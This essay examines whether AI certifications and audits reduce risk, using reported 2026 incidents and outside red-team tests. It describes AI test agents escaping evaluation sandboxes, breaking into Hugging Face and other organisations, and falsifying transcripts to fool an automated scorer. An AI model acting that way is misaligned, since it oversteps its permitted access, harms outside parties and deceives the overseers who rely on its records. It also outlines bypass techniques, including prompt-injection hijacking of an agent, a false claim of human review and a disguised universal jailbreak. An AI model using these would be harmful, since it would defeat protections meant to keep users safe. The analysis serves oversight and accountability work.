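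On 10 July an agent found working login details exposed on the internet for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs, stored at Hugging Face, would show how the scorer worked. The next day they were running their own code on the company's servers. About 1,200 agents used the message board during the period Wijk and colleagues studied, and roughly 700 of them took part in the attack. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical.

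OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the models also compromised part of its own research systems. It attributed the attack mainly to a research model used only internally. OpenAI had missed several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The security news site CyberScoop reported that the behaviour had emerged more than two months before the attack. OpenAI concluded that its training of the models was as much to blame as its security.

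Anthropic's incidents seem to have had a simpler cause. Freedman and Hadfield explained that a contractor had mistakenly left the test computers connected to the internet. On 30 July the company disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, the Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

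### Whether the failed controls were in scope

OpenAI's description of its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't make clear whether the certificate covers the July tests. The models tested included GPT-5.6 Sol, which presumably counts as one of OpenAI's "consumer and business" models, and the internal research model, which presumably doesn't. The standard requires a firm to define how it tests its AI systems, so an auditor could have asked how OpenAI isolated the computers it used to test GPT-5.6 Sol. But an auditor who sampled only OpenAI's pre-release product tests might never have come across the shared software store. The certificate's full scope statement might settle the question, but OpenAI's security page gives only a summary.

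The security credentials are easier to judge. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), which the company updated two weeks after the attack, lists what its SOC 2 report and its security, privacy and government credentials cover. All ten entries are customer products. The research network where the agents escaped is not listed, so the auditors could have done their work correctly without examining the controls that failed.

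OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the guardrails the company uses in its customer products would have detected the incident as unsafe. If that is right, OpenAI already had a suitable way to detect such incidents but wasn't relying on it where its models were most dangerous. A certificate for the products could have been accurate and still misled outsiders about how the company handled its riskiest work.

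The same question applies to Anthropic's certificate. The standard includes controls on suppliers, so an auditor could have asked how Anthropic supervised the contractor that set up its tests. But those tests were in scope only if the certificate covers how the company evaluates its models, not just how it sells and supports them.

The ladder of evidence from the start of this subject shows how little a document audit could have established about OpenAI's test computers.

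| Step | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Documents written | The company intended to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other |
| Controls operating | The agents got around the isolation through a shared software store |
| Hazards removed | A route to outside systems remained open |
| Harm reduced | Hugging Face suffered a break-in, but nobody knows what would have happened without certification |

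A certificate can reduce a firm's risk even if the firm still has an incident. Suppose a developer running such tests without a certificate has a 90 percent chance of a break-in each year, and certification halves this to 45 percent. Two certified developers would still both have a break-in about one year in five. The public record for such a year would look just as it does now, even though the certificates had been very valuable.

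Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic with developers that have no certificate would not help much in judging whether certification reduces risk. A company that runs fewer hacking tests has fewer chances for an agent to escape, and one that doesn't search its logs may have had an escape without knowing it. Anthropic found breaches that went back months, so the number of incidents a developer reports depends partly on how thoroughly it searches.

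### What certifiers and developers did afterwards

Both companies kept advertising their certificates. OpenAI's security page had the same wording in October 2026 as in June. Anthropic still listed ISO/IEC 42001 for its commercial products in late November, and the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) was still online on 1 December. None of these pages mentions a suspension or a certifier's finding.

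A suspension lasting into the autumn therefore seems unlikely, although registries can be slow to update. A certifier may still have acted privately, for example by making a special visit, finding a serious fault and accepting a plan to fix it. It would normally need the client's consent to publish any of this, so customers can't tell whether it investigated thoroughly or did nothing. If OpenAI got its certificate in May or June 2026, its first routine surveillance audit would not be due until about mid-2027.

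The publicly known changes came from the developers. OpenAI's technical report sets out plans for stricter limits on network access, tighter confinement of running agents, regular automated security tests, and more monitoring of agents' written reasoning. The company also planned to change how it trains models and to centralize its incident response. Anthropic halted its external hacking evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks, as it announced on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

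The July attack showed that a test agent could reach outside systems, and OpenAI's first fixes did not close every route. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet addresses and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause other work in which its most capable models used tools. Contacting a chatbot is much less serious than breaking into a company, and the new monitoring may have helped OpenAI catch this agent.

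### METR's investigation inside OpenAI

OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July. In a later update, OpenAI (2026) said it was working with the security company CrowdStrike, and with METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study the risks of AI. Two METR researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, then investigated how the agents behaved.

They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. The company gave them more than 1,000 unredacted transcripts of what the agents thought and did, and its staff answered questions and collected extra data. They had far more access than a certifier normally gets. A management-system audit might have established only that OpenAI had a procedure for isolating test agents.

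METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it did rely on free computing credits from the company. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, the California State Senate's summary of press coverage, reports that the investigators used about $400,000 of these credits to have AI models read the transcripts. The model that analysed the evidence came from the same family as the models that took part in the attack, so it may share their blind spots, though this doesn't mean its analysis was wrong. An investigator who needs $400,000 of credits from the company under investigation also cannot easily continue if that company objects.

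OpenAI also asked the investigators to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). This excluded earlier incidents in training, the damage to OpenAI's own systems, the company's internal investigation and its planned fixes. The investigators could therefore describe in detail what the agents did, but could not judge whether managers should have stopped them sooner. The evidence of missed warnings came from OpenAI, which deserves some credit for publishing it.

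OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where the report notes it, the company removed nothing important to their conclusions. OpenAI also commented on emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some edits in response. According to Jefferson Public Radio, the roughly 200 researchers who signed September's open letter want evaluators to have full editorial control. METR's terms did not meet that standard, although the report was unflattering to OpenAI.

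At least 20 percent of the agents in the investigators' data showed a clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, agents had replaced the command they really ran with a different one. The falsifications the investigators saw were all small, and the agents said they wanted to fool the automatic scorer, not people. But an auditor who picked 20 of these transcripts at random would have a 77 percent chance of getting at least one with a false entry, and might not notice it. Auditors therefore need a second record that the agents can't alter, such as one kept by the network equipment.

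METR has since argued for broader investigations. It wants outsiders to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the bad behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower one could give the public the basic facts sooner.

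More time on site also has a drawback. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors who sit alongside a company's staff start to see them as friends and find it harder to criticise them. But he also said that giving an auditor only documents, even a million of them, has the same effect as giving none, because auditors "need access to people, primarily".

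### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The two sides disagree about why they were fired.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. In a post on 8 October, reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had told him it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR, but had given him no details and put nothing in writing. He added that "talking to METR was my job". He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told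 him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking company secrets and denied sharing any. Wang warned that remaining staff would conclude they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups.

OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had described in their open letter. They wrote that the firings "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for that. They also said the company agreed with the letter about keeping models easy to monitor and was completing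 contracts with outside assessors.

Neither side has published conclusive evidence. OpenAI may have good reasons for keeping personnel records private, and a company that lets outsiders see its secrets has to be able to enforce rules about them. But its statement leaves out what the researchers shared and with whom. Zvi writes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, which is better evidence of OpenAI's reputation than of what happened.

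The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to scale back its work with METR. In November the company announced embedded assessors from four organisations, so it had not abandoned outside assessment in general.

Even if OpenAI's account is correct, the dismissals could make audits less effective. Suppose an assessor asks an engineer whether a test computer has ever connected to the internet by accident. An engineer who isn't sure what the rules allow, and who has just seen three colleagues lose their jobs, may refer the question to the legal department. A written agreement could reduce this problem by listing what staff may tell each assessor and protecting anyone who keeps to it. A certifier could check that such an agreement exists and ask staff in private whether they trust it.

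### Compliance when firms interpret the rules themselves

The incidents involve a few developers in a single year. Researchers have also studied how larger groups of firms respond to AI rules.

New York City began enforcing its law on AI hiring tools in July 2023. An employer that uses such a tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test it for race and sex bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell applicants about the tool. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers soon after enforcement began. They found audit reports from 18 employers, about 5 percent, and notices to applicants from 13.

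The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. The law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human decisions, and each employer judges for itself whether its tool does so. An employer with no report might not use AI, might use it in a way the law doesn't cover, or might be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell these cases apart.

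Nearly all the published audits had good results. Auditors calculate an impact ratio, which compares the rate at which the tool selects one group with the rate for the group it selects at the highest rate. If a tool selects 40 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.75. Employment lawyers often treat anything below 0.8 as a warning sign, and almost every published ratio was above that. The tools may have been fair, but employers that got bad results could also have published nothing. They could have stopped using the tool, which would have helped applicants, or decided that the law didn't apply to them, which would have helped only the employers.

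Enforcement did not improve much over the next two years. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department responsible for the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints and received only two in two years, and applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool if they don't know an employer used it.

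The closest comparison for frontier developers is a study of voluntary commitments to the White House. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight commitments, on matters such as outside testing and the protection of model weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed about keeping them. The average score was 53 percent. For protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

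A zero in this study means that a company disclosed nothing that met the criteria. The company may have had strong security but not described it publicly, because a description could help thieves. OpenAI received the highest overall score, 83 percent. About a year later, its agents broke out of their test environment. The study never claimed to predict such incidents, but a buyer who used its scores to find the safest developer would mainly have learned which company published the most.

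Developers also describe their own controls to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, under a voluntary reporting scheme. OpenAI's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* says that a model with "Critical" capabilities needs sufficient safeguards before anyone develops it further. It also says that the company's system for classifying AI risks draws on ISO/IEC 27001. This is evidence for the first step of the ladder, because outsiders can see what the rule is. To reach the second step, somebody would have to pick a model and check when OpenAI measured its capabilities, what safeguards were working that day, and whether development continued.

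These studies show that firms often disclose little when they can decide for themselves whether a rule applies or what counts as meeting it, though none of the studies measured harm. An outside certifier would remove some of firms' freedom to make these decisions, provided it could challenge their account of which systems the rule covers.

### Flaws that outside testers found and developers fixed

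Testers who attacked AI systems directly have had better results. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate websites on a user's behalf. OpenAI's engineers at first thought that other protections would stop attackers from exploiting the flaws. CAISI's testers got past those protections by combining the flaws with a hidden instruction that hijacked the agent. Their attack worked about half the time.

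An attacker who exploited the flaws could have taken control of the computer the agent was working on and impersonated the user on any website where the user was logged in. OpenAI said in September 2025 that it had fixed the flaws within one business day of receiving the report.

In the same year, the UK government's AI Security Institute tested the safeguards OpenAI uses to stop people from getting help with biological weapons. OpenAI gave the testers versions of its models without some of the usual protections and let them see the reasoning of the program that monitors conversations, neither of which was available to ordinary users. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports, and the company changed its software, its enforcement rules and the training of its filters in response.

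Anthropic has described similar work with both governments. Testers bypassed one of its filters by falsely claiming that a person had already reviewed the conversation. They also found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards for many different harmful requests. It disguised the requests in a form that the filters didn't detect. Anthropic said that it redesigned part of its safeguards instead of just blocking that method. This is the better response, because an attacker can easily vary a blocked method.

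Some safeguards have become much harder to bypass. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the UK institute compared two models released six months apart. Its experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first and more than seven hours in the second. They still succeeded with every system they tested. A determined group can spend seven hours on an attack, but the delay would discourage many people and give the developer more time to notice. The outside tests probably contributed to this improvement, but the developers were also working on the problem, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

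The favourable cases are selective too. Developers like to announce flaws that they have fixed, and a tester who needs their permission to publish may not be free to describe one that they haven't. A fairer measure would be the percentage of serious flaws reported by outside testers in a year that the developer fixed within, say, 30 days. If a developer fixed 36 of 40 reported flaws in that time, the public would learn more from the four that remained than from the fixes it announced.

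These tests provide evidence for the third step of the ladder, because the fix closed a route that an attacker could have used. Neither government issued a certificate, and the developers had invited the tests voluntarily. The improvement came from a skilled tester who found the flaw and an engineer who repaired it. A certifier's record that the tests took place would not have made ChatGPT Agent any safer.

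A repair can be credited to certification if the test that led to it would not otherwise have happened. For example, a developer might run the test because its largest customer demands a certificate that requires it. If a developer already invites government testers to examine every new agent, the same certificate would only record testing that was already taking place.

The requirement also has to cover repairs. Certifiers can accept a plan to fix a minor fault, but a plan to fix a flaw like the one in ChatGPT Agent would protect nobody until engineers carried it out. A certifier could withhold the certificate until the original testers had repeated their attack and failed, then ask them to try variations. This would take a few more days of testing and give the buyer evidence that the developer had removed the hazard.
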